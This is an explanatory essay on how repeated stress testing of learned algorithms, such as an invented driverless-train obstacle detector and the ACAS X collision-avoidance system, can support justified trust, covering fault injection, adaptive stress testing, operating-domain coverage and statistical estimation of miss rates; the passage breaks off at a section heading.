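# Repeated stress testing of AI algorithms as a basis for trust in safety-critical automation

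## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Safety-critical automation, such as railway signalling, an autopilot or the controller of a chemical plant, can kill, injure or cause serious damage if it fails. For decades engineers built such systems from rules that people had written and could check one by one. Many newer systems include a learned algorithm, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Assessors cannot tell from its design what it will do in unusual conditions, so they have to test it. A stress test deliberately runs the system in harder conditions than normal, including faults and poor inputs, to learn how and when it fails. A common claim is that repeating these tests throughout a system's service life gives people better grounds to trust the algorithm and helps its function continue when something breaks.

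Official bodies already rely on versions of this claim. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends testing AI systems before deployment "and regularly while in operation". In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine national agencies recommend continuous testing of AI in physical control systems. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless road vehicles, which "aim to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their test environments are credible and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The draft version included periodic independent audits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone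 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These rules hardly amount to a stress-testing regime, however. GlobalAutoRegs records the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts as saying that they rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

### A driverless train in the rain

In an invented example, a driverless train carries a forward-facing camera, and a learned algorithm processes the pictures to detect obstacles on the track. The detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 50 in heavy rain. Of the obstacles the train encounters, 5% appear in heavy rain and the rest in clear weather.

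Over 100,000 encounters, a round figure far higher than one train would ever reach, the detector would miss about 95 obstacles in clear weather and about 100 in rain. Rain accounts for a twentieth of the encounters but slightly more than half of the misses, and a test programme run only on dry days would find none of the misses that occur in rain.

The numbers do not describe a real train, but German projects have worked on similar systems. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, which built a safety argument for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. The paper lists fog and heavy rain as conditions that significantly affect safety. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* gives an expected shortage of drivers as a main reason for developing such trains; at the highest grade of automation, nobody on board drives, though a control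 centre can intervene. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, another project, AutomatedTrain, chose a less demanding setting for its two prototypes, with shunting and parking runs without passengers at no more than 40 km/h.

### Why learned algorithms raise the question

In conventional software, engineers work down from a requirement to the code. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes how each high-level requirement breaks down into more detailed ones, with traceable links between the levels. Engineers can break down a rule such as "keep the brakes on while a door is open" in this way. Testers can then check the parts and use the results to argue that the whole system follows the rule.

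Engineers cannot break down "detect obstacles" in the same way, because nobody can list, in terms of pixels, everything that a fallen tree or a child on the track might look like from a moving train. Instead, they collect pictures, label the ones that contain obstacles, and let a training procedure adjust the algorithm's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The pictures partly replace the specification, but imprecisely, as Dstl points out. If the collection contains few pictures of heavy rain, it only weakly specifies what the algorithm must do in heavy rain, and reading the code will not reveal the gap.

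The written specification may be incomplete from the start. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck", because formal verification, testing and monitoring in service all need a stated property to check against, yet safety requirements for learned physical systems rarely come as complete formal specifications. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out the method that safe.trAIn used, says that the complexity of the system and its surroundings also makes convincing evidence of safety hard to derive.

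Trust in a learned algorithm therefore has to depend more on testing than trust in conventional software does. The lack of a full specification also makes testing harder, because somebody must decide case by case what the right output would have been. When a test fails, engineers can usually trace the failure to a faulty line in ordinary code, but Dstl notes that it can be difficult to know what to change in a learned algorithm.

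### Two meanings of "reinforce trust"

The claim that testing reinforces trust may mean that testing increases trust or that it makes trust better justified. Official wording tends towards the first meaning. The UN rules are supposed to "strengthen" trust, and a draft ISO/IEC standard calls the assessment of robustness (how well a system maintains its performance as conditions vary) "one key step to build trust" in neural networks.

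Suppose the railway has tested its detector only in clear weather, and the control centre staff assume that it misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in any weather. Engineers then test it in heavy rain and find that it misses 1 in 50. If the staff take in this result, they will trust the detector less on wet days, as they should. The test has done damage in the first meaning, but in the second it has served its purpose, because the staff now expect roughly what the detector can deliver. A long series of dry-weather tests ending in an impressive certificate could raise trust without correcting the staff's error about rain.

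The second meaning is the one worth defending. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review of how people come to depend on machines, advises designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and eventually ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

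The meaning chosen also affects which tests people run. Dstl wants assessors to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and says that anyone who finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough. An organisation that runs tests to raise trust has a reason to stop looking for such evidence early.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because someone who could verify every output, or who had nothing to lose, would have little need for trust.

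Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, the act of depending on the system, is the behaviour at the end. A test report may change a belief at the start of the sequence, but its effect can be lost at any later step. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*; a nervous passenger on a driverless train is one example.

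A popular alternative, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. On that definition, a rain test that changed a controller's opinion of the detector but not what she was prepared to do would not have changed her trust. Lee and See's definition separates attitude from intention, which helps show where a test result stopped having an effect.

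Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there, and trustworthy without qualification when it does so throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may operate. Suppose the highest miss rate the railway will tolerate is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The detector is then trustworthy in clear weather but not in heavy rain, and so it is untrustworthy overall. The railway could make it trustworthy overall by removing heavy rain from the permitted conditions. This would not improve the detector, and the train would have to stop in heavy rain unless some other means of detecting obstacles took over. The definition also assumes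 that the requirements are clear enough to check, but Liebherr and colleagues say that AI systems built from data typically come with little specification.

Reliability is a narrower term. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an international standard's definition: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers usually express reliability as a probability, which for the detector is naturally measured per encounter. The detector's reliability is 99.9% in clear weather and 98% in heavy rain, so a figure means little unless the weather is specified. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, but it also lists other properties, including safety and security. A detector that raised the alarm at every shadow would never miss an obstacle, but its false alarms would make it impossible for a railway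 to run a timetable.

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a detector. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), we rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope and are frustrated or disappointed if it fails, but only someone we trusted can betray us. The same work reports a contrary view from Simion and Kelp, who hold that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that an artefact disposed to meet those norms can be trustworthy in the full sense. The dispute matters more for blame than for testing. Passengers who feel betrayed after a collision can still feel betrayed by the railway, and Lee and See's definition of trust does not require that a machine be capable of betrayal.

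Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A stress test provides information about performance. Information about process is scarce for a learned algorithm, since even specialists may be unable to say how it reached a given output. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile, so trust based on test results alone may be fragile even when the results are sound.

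### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the claim depends on six premises.

1. Stress tests reveal failures that matter.
2. Their results support an estimate of the system's reliability in service.
3. Knowing the failures lets designers prepare fallbacks and check that they work.
4. Repeating the tests catches changes in the system or its surroundings.
5. People adjust their trust to the evidence.
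6. The system behaves in tests as it does in service.

If all six premises hold, repeated stress testing gives trust a better basis and helps the function keep working through failures. Each premise can hold under one condition and fail under another, so the argument is not all-or-nothing like a proof. Safety engineers also use "valid" differently from logicians. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, cites the safety standard UL 4600, under which an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. The six premises still need such evidence for the argument to be valid in this sense.

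The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. For the function to continue, the tests must find the important failures (1), designers must use that knowledge to build a working fallback (3), and the findings must stay current (4) and carry over to service (6). A fallback is whatever takes over when the algorithm cannot cope: a simpler mode, a backup system or a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that fault tests measure both whether a failure occurs and whether the system detects it, contains it and then falls back appropriately. Stopping the train in heavy rain is often safe, but it does not keep the service going. Dstl likewise points out that an autonomous system that spends most of its time in a stationary safe state is not much use.

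Better grounds for trust require the estimate of reliability (2) rather than the fallback. For the train, that estimate depends on the miss rate in each kind of weather and the share of encounters that happen in rain, so the same detector would have a worse record on a wetter line. These grounds can improve without any change in people's attitudes, but people must respond to the evidence (5) for their trust to actually rest on it. Where the fallback is a human operator, however, the grounds for trust also depend on attitudes, because a controller who trusts the detector too much in the rain may not be ready to step in.

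Experience in safe.trAIn suggests that several of the premises are hard to satisfy. Zeller and Schnitzer found usable methods for many of the weaknesses they listed, but the project could not demonstrate a sufficient remedy for some. One was unreliability in corner cases, the rare combinations of circumstances that a test programme must find for premise 1 to hold. Another was the gap between synthetic and real data, which bears on premise 6. If the test rain is simulated, the rate of 1 in 50 directly describes only simulated rain. For drift in the operating data, the concern of premise 4, methods existed in the literature but the project had not applied them to its train. The project did not address uncertainty in the detector's outputs, although a fallback needs some such signal to take over in time.

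Premise 4 has the widest support as a claim that repeated testing is necessary. Liebherr and colleagues point to repairs and ageing sensors as reasons a system's trustworthiness changes over its life. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), which is about a quite different kind of machine, concludes that trustworthiness "cannot be established once and for all". Even if repeated testing is necessary, it may not catch these changes in time.

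Premise 5 is about people, so no test of the detector can support it. Asking the control centre's staff how much they trust the detector would not settle it either. Raees and Papangelis argue from their review that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Of the 22 experiments they selected, 20 used novices, so even the better measures have rarely been used with professionals. For the train, premise 5 would need evidence that controllers step in more readily when it rains and leave the detector alone when it is dry.

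## What a stress test is and how one is run

A stress test of the railway's obstacle detector might add heavy rain, a dirty lens or pictures that arrive late. Somebody has to choose these harder conditions, and the first premise of the argument, that stress tests reveal failures that matter, depends largely on that choice.

### How it differs from other checks

Developers usually check a learned algorithm by its average score on held-out data. They set aside part of the pictures they have collected, train the algorithm on the rest and count its errors on the held-out part. Both parts come from the same collection, so the score measures performance in that collection's mix of conditions. If heavy rain were as common in the railway's held-out pictures as on its line, the detector would score about 99.8%, and that average would not show that it misses obstacles twenty times as often in heavy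 rain as in clear weather.

A robustness proof shows mathematically that an output cannot change while the input stays within a stated bound, such as no pixel becoming more than 1% brighter or darker. The proof covers every picture inside the bound, which no amount of testing can do. But heavy rain changes many pixels by far more than 1%, and nobody has a simple mathematical description of all the pictures that rain can produce.

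The ISO/IEC 24029 series, the international standards on the robustness of neural networks, sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. The second part covers formal methods, which include proofs. A stress test on prepared pictures is statistical, while a trial with a real train on a wet track is closer to empirical. The series describes these methods but leaves users to decide what miss rate is tolerable.

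In adversarial testing, the tester plays an attacker and looks for the input most likely to fool the system, however rarely it would arise by accident. An example is a printed pattern that makes a person invisible to the detector. Stress tests mostly cover faults and conditions that occur without an attacker. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for software agents, injecting misconfigurations, outages and malformed outputs but excluding intelligent attackers. Automated search combines the two approaches, using an attacker's methods but preferring likely disturbances.

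### Equal scores, different failures

Much of the current vocabulary for stress testing comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which describes three kinds of stress test for a trained model.

- A stratified evaluation splits an existing test set by some feature and computes a score for each group. The railway could score its dry and wet pictures separately.
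- A shifted evaluation uses new data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as added noise or a different camera.
- A contrastive evaluation uses matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same fallen tree with and without rain, and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

Stratified evaluation needs no new pictures, but it can only cover conditions already in the collection. It can also mislead about the cause of a poor score. Rainy pictures tend to be darker, so a poor score in the wet group might be due to poor light, an explanation that matched pictures rule out.

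D'Amour and colleagues used such tests to show that models with nearly the same average score can perform differently under stress. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. On ordinary held-out photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

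One medical model looks for diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. Ten copies of it varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly identical error patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the training data and the held-out test, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. These models are old, but the effect also appeared in a larger and more accurate classifier in the same study, so higher accuracy alone did not remove it. For the railway, this means that the result of a rain test applies to the copy of the detector that was tested. A copy retrained on the same pictures could have the same average score but a quite different miss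 rate in heavy rain.

### Making the inputs worse by degrees

The simplest way to run a stress test is to worsen one property of the input in steps and measure performance at each step. The result is a curve of performance against severity.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that tested learned models controlling a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It kept the simulated tasks fixed and changed the robot's equipment in eleven ways, including the camera's position and field of view, how strongly the arm carries out commands, and the wear on the gripper's pads. Each change had five levels of severity. The average success rates of the eight models that attempted all the tasks were as follows.

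| Severity | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% |

On average, the models tolerated the mildest changes, and their success rate fell fastest between levels 3 and 4. But results varied widely by type of change. At level 3, success ranged from 44.8% when the main camera had moved to 93.1% when the model received noisy reports of the arm's position. The designers also defined the levels themselves, so "level 3" has no meaning outside this benchmark. A railway would do better to use physical units such as millimetres of rain per hour, so that it could compare the breaking point with its weather records.

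Severe conditions can also make the task impossible. Cui and colleagues checked for this by confirming that one of the models, or a controller that knew about the change, had solved each condition at least once. In the worst rain, the camera's picture may contain no trace of the obstacle. Missing it is just as dangerous as missing a visible one, but more training will not prevent the miss, so the railway needs another sensor or a lower speed.

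### Injecting faults

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, unlike a bad-weather test, which degrades the input while all the equipment still works. Engineers have long done this to hardware, and Netflix popularized it in software by causing failures in its own running systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to agents built on language models, and also tests their consistency and robustness. For robots and vehicles, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor bias, wrong timestamps, processing delay, weakened actuators, network loss and low power among the faults worth injecting.

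The tester first decides which faults to inject, where, and for how long. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which recur until someone repairs them, from transient faults, which pass by themselves, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. To get a realistic mixture, they classified 57,240 discussion threads about the software tools that agents use and injected faults in the proportions reported there. The agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of the two language models lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one. People report persistent, reproducible faults more readily than fleeting ones, so the researchers treat their mixture as a stress profile and make no claim about how often tools fail in use.

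Mechanical faults need separate tests. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) points out that most robustness tests for robots disturb either the input the model receives or the command it issues. When a joint locks or its friction rises, the arm may not follow the command, even if the image and the command are both fine. Worn brakes are the equivalent on a train. A detector may raise the alarm 400 metres before an obstacle, but the train will still hit it if the brakes need more than 400 metres to stop the train.

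The tester then has to confirm that the fault reached the system, a step that is easy to overlook. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, set a simulator to delay a robot's view of the scene by up to 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history when the robot first looked, so the real delay never exceeded 0.5 seconds. Without checking, he would have concluded that the robot could tolerate a delay three times as long as the one it faced. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed messages between cooperating agents and counted a fault only if it had reached the receiving agent. Some runs ended before the chosen message was due, and counting them would have distorted the results.

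Running the same stress test on a second system helps show whether the algorithm being tested caused a failure. Joy ran the same simulated faults on a robot directed by a language model and on one that followed a fixed script. Excluding the runs in which he corrupted the language model's written plan, both robots succeeded in the same 33 of 60 trials. A slipping grip or an unreachable target evidently caused failure whichever planner was used, so blaming the language model for those failures would have been a mistake. The study covers a single simulated task with five trials at each setting, so the method deserves more weight than the figures.

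### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who pick conditions and faults by hand tend to pick the ones they already suspect. Automated search can find combinations that nobody thought of. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential method of the same name, which treats stress testing as an optimisation problem.

The method needs a simulator that contains both the system and its surroundings. At each time step t, the simulation is in some state sₜ and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A probability model, p(xₜ | sₜ), specifies how likely each disturbance is in that state. If E is the set of states that count as failures and n is the last step, the task is to choose the disturbances that

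maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E.

The search looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because a thorough search can nearly always find some failure. For example, a tree can fall across the track ten metres in front of a train, where no detector will help.

There are far too many sequences to try them all, so a reinforcement learning program, which learns from trial and reward, chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely sequence. If the run ends in failure, the program also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from a failure. The penalty distinguishes near misses from runs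 that never came close to failure, which guides the program towards failures. If the bonus is large enough, the program first searches for any failure and then for a more likely one.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a near-collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Starting from 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 18. Starting from 100 encounters among three aircraft, it found them in 25. Plain random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

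The 18% figure is the rate at which the search found near-collisions, not the system's failure rate. The starting positions were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the program then steered each encounter towards one. In a separate evaluation on nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

The individual failures are more informative than their number. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and rose towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. This weakness arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it, so the search had found a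 known fault that experts considered important.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. A railway could use this variant after every detector update to look for obstacles that the old version catches and the new one misses. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the original method to road vehicles. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it on the software that predicts an aircraft's path and found more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods did.

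### What to measure

Graded tests measure the failure rate under each condition and the severity at which that rate becomes unacceptable. Search-based tests show how a failure happens, but they provide neither measurement.

A stress test can record the type of failure as well as the success rate. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the images from a robot arm's wrist camera with either black images or endless repeats of the last image. GR00T, one of the models they tested, completed its task in 8% of the trials with black images and 0% of those with frozen ones. But the arm exceeded its joint speed limits in 3.3% of the trials with black images and 82% of those with frozen ones. The success rates alone would have made the two faults look about equally harmful.

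A model can also complete its task unsafely. In ten trials on a real robot with the main camera blacked out, another model put the block in the bowl nine times, but in two of those nine the arm hit something else on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore sorts results into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. For example, a train that stops for a shadow has failed safely. If it gets past a fallen branch only because the branch happens to lie clear of the wheels, the result is an unsafe success.

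The other measurement is whether the system signals that it is in difficulty, because any fallback depends on that signal. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of the failures for which they had complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2%, because the receiving agent could still process what was left. Cameras can also fail without an obvious sign. A frozen picture of an empty track looks normal, whereas a black picture is easy to recognise as a fault.

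### Covering the operating conditions

In conventional software, test coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests have run. This is a poor measure of how thoroughly a learned algorithm has been tested, since a single image may run nearly all of its code. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a shift towards covering the operational design domain instead. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, expects to require test data that cover the whole domain, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026).

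*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every situation. Testers therefore divide each condition into ranges and try to cover the combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If the railway divides rain, light, train speed, obstacle size and track curvature into four ranges each, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of ranges at least once, which here takes only 16 well-chosen combinations. However, it may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a small obstacle, a curve and dusk.

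Wide ranges can also hide failures. If "rain" is a single range, a test in drizzle counts as covering it, even if the system would fail in a downpour. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* warns against groupings that mask differences relevant to safety, though it allows testers to drop physically impossible combinations.

Full coverage in this sense differs from a representative sample. A test set that covers every combination equally contains far more heavy rain than the train will meet, so its overall miss rate is not the miss rate in service. Estimating the miss rate in service from the test results requires a statistical calculation that uses the frequency of each condition.

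### A test plan for the detector

The railway should first decide what counts as a miss. A sensible definition is that the detector fails to raise an alarm in time for the train to stop before the obstacle, so a late detection also counts. The railway can then combine the methods as follows.

| Test | What the railway varies | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scores | Nothing: it sorts existing recordings by weather, light and obstacle | Miss rate in each group |
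| Paired pictures | Rain, in otherwise identical scenes | Obstacles detected only in the dry version |
| Graded stress | Rainfall per hour; share of the lens covered in dirt | Miss rate at each level, and the level at which it becomes intolerable |
| Injected faults | Black, frozen, late or missing pictures; a camera knocked out of line; worn brakes | Type of failure, and whether the system gives a warning |
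| Automated search | Speed, rain, light, delay and obstacle position, in a simulator | Likeliest sequences that end in a collision, sorted by cause |

The subgroup scores come first because they take almost no effort and show where to look. If they show that the detector does worse in rain, the paired pictures can confirm that rain is the cause, and the graded tests can measure how much rain the detector can handle. The railway should also repeat the faults in different weather, because a delay that is harmless on a clear day may use up the little time left when rain has already made detection late.

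Staged trials on a test track are expensive, and running them under stress produces more failures to study from the same number of trials. The railway could expect about 10 misses in 500 encounters in heavy rain, but would probably see none in 500 encounters in clear weather.

The test plan depends on the sensor. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, examine each sensor type's weaknesses in bad weather separately, and say that future research still needs datasets covering such weather. If the railway added a radar, it would need new graded tests for the radar and new fault tests for the two sensors together, including cases where they disagree.

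### Whether the failures found are the ones that matter

A search can find only failures that its simulator and its model of disturbances can represent. Lee and colleagues simulated sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search could not have found a collision that began with a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the instruction. Likewise, if the railway's simulator omits spray from passing trains, the search cannot find failures caused by spray. When a search finds no failure, the result does not show whether none exists or the program missed it.

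Tests chosen by hand have the same limitation. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier benchmarks for robot arms varied the camera's viewpoint and the scene but left out faults such as poor calibration between camera and arm, so a model could look robust while depending heavily on one set-up. They compared two versions of a model, one with extra training on an earlier benchmark's visual disturbances. That version succeeded more often when the camera had turned (86.7% against 70.1%), when it had moved (78.7% against 59.0%) and when the main camera's field of view had changed (92.2% against 87.4%). The two versions were within two percentage points of each other on the other eight changes, including calibration, so the extra training did not protect the model from faults that leave the camera's picture unchanged.

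A long list of failures can also be less varied than it looks. *Dynasto* (2026), a search method for automated driving, found roughly 200 distinct failures for each system under test, and these reduced to about 12 patterns, such as a failure to brake for a slowing vehicle. The 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed came from 10 starting encounters. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) measures the diversity of failures separately from their number, because two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping failures by cause. If the railway found 300 misses and 290 of them involved low sun behind the obstacle, it would have learned very little about misses in other conditions.

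A failure in a simulator may not occur in reality. Most of this research uses simulators. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Beyond Component Testing*, 175 used a simulated environment and 54 a real one. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures in a substitute that is easier to test often do not occur in the real system. Its method uses a few results from the real system to correct the substitute's predictions, then chooses which scenarios to test on the real system. In tests on driving and robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods.

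In a small comparison by Suh and colleagues, losing the wrist camera did more damage than losing the main one, both in simulation and on a real robot. With the main camera blacked out, however, the same type of model succeeded in 29% of simulated trials and in nine of ten real ones, although the robot and the task were different. The simulator was a fair guide to which fault was worse, but it did not reliably predict how often a fault would cause a failure. On that evidence, the railway can use simulation to decide which failures to look for, but it should reproduce the important ones on a real track, with a dummy obstacle and real water on the lens, before it relies on any of the rates.

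## From test results to an estimate of reliability in service

Track trials can give the railway the detector's two miss rates, 1 in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 50 in heavy rain. In service the train runs in both kinds of weather, so neither figure is the detector's miss rate there. Premise 2 of the argument is that test results support an estimate of that service rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason to doubt it. They regard stress testing of software as at best an aid to debugging, and as much less useful for measuring dependability. On their account, a program's reliability depends on its environment, and in 1993 nobody knew how to describe the stress of one environment in a way that related it to another.

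An obstacle detector is a somewhat easier case, because heavy rain is an obvious source of stress and people can measure how often it occurs.

### Weighting test results by the service mix

The service rate is the average of the two miss rates, weighted by the share of encounters in each kind of weather:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00095 + 0.00100 = 0.00195

The detector would miss 0.195% of encounters, or about 1 in 513. On a line where 20% of encounters happened in heavy rain, the same detector would miss 0.48%.

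The 5% is a share of encounters, which may differ from the share of hours with heavy rain. Storms bring down trees, so heavy rain probably accounts for a larger share of encounters than of hours. If the true share of encounters were 10%, the service rate would be 0.29%, about 50% higher, with no change in the detector. The estimate therefore depends on records of when obstacles appear as well as on the tests.

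A stress test deliberately uses a different mix of conditions from service. Suppose the railway runs 1,000 trials, half in clear weather and half in heavy rain. It should expect about 10.5 misses, a raw score of 1.05%, more than five times the service rate. To correct the score, it weights each miss by the condition's share in service divided by its share in the test.

| Weather | Trials | Expected misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
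|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 0.5 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Heavy rain | 500 | 10 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.5 | | 1.95 |

The weighted total of 1.95 misses in 1,000 trials is the 0.195% again.

Statisticians call the general form of this correction importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that situation x arises in service and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. If m(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n trials is

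(1/n) × Σ m(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

On average this equals the service rate, because the tester's choice of situations, q, cancels out. It works only if the tester knows q and gives every situation that could cause a miss some chance of selection. If fog never appeared in the test, for example, no weighting can make up for its absence. The railway also cannot reweight failures from an automated search in this way, because a program that steers towards failure does not draw its situations with known probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that developers have used importance sampling to test whole automated vehicles, but that such accelerated methods typically need a validated simulation, detailed failure data or a fully specified set of prior beliefs.

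Reweighting removes the bias in the raw score but not the noise. In 500 clear-weather trials the detector has a 61% chance of missing nothing, in which case the weighted estimate will be only about 0.1%. A single clear-weather miss raises it to about 0.29%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, roughly what 1,000 encounters in the ordinary service mix would give. The overall estimate would be most precise with about 19% of the trials in rain, which is more than rain's share in service but far less than half. An equal split is useful for measuring performance in rain, but it is a rather inefficient way to estimate the overall rate.

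### What a run without misses supports

Tests of a good detector will often produce no misses at all. Such a run does not show that the miss rate is zero, but it counts against high rates. If the detector misses a proportion p of obstacles and the trials are independent, the chance that it detects n obstacles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The railway can claim, at 95% confidence, that its detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 in clear weather after 2,995 trials without a miss, and no more than 1 in 50 in heavy rain after 149. When the miss rate p is small, the required number of trials n is approximately 3/p.

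Here, "95% confidence" means that a detector that missed more than 1 in 1,000 would pass the clear-weather test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a detector that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

The test is also hard to pass. The detector in the example misses exactly 1 in 1,000 in clear weather, so it would fail about 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 28,000. The railway could allow one miss and run about 4,740 trials instead, but it must decide this in advance. If it extends the test after every miss until the figures look acceptable, a bad detector has several chances to pass.

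To support the overall miss rate of 0.195%, the railway needs 3,144 encounters without a miss if it tests each kind of weather separately, but only 1,535 if it tests in the service mix. But just 77 or so of those 1,535 would fall in heavy rain, and 77 detections in a row support a claim of no better than about 1 miss in 26. The smaller test would therefore support the average but leave the control centre with a poor idea of what to expect in heavy rain.

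### What the calculation assumes

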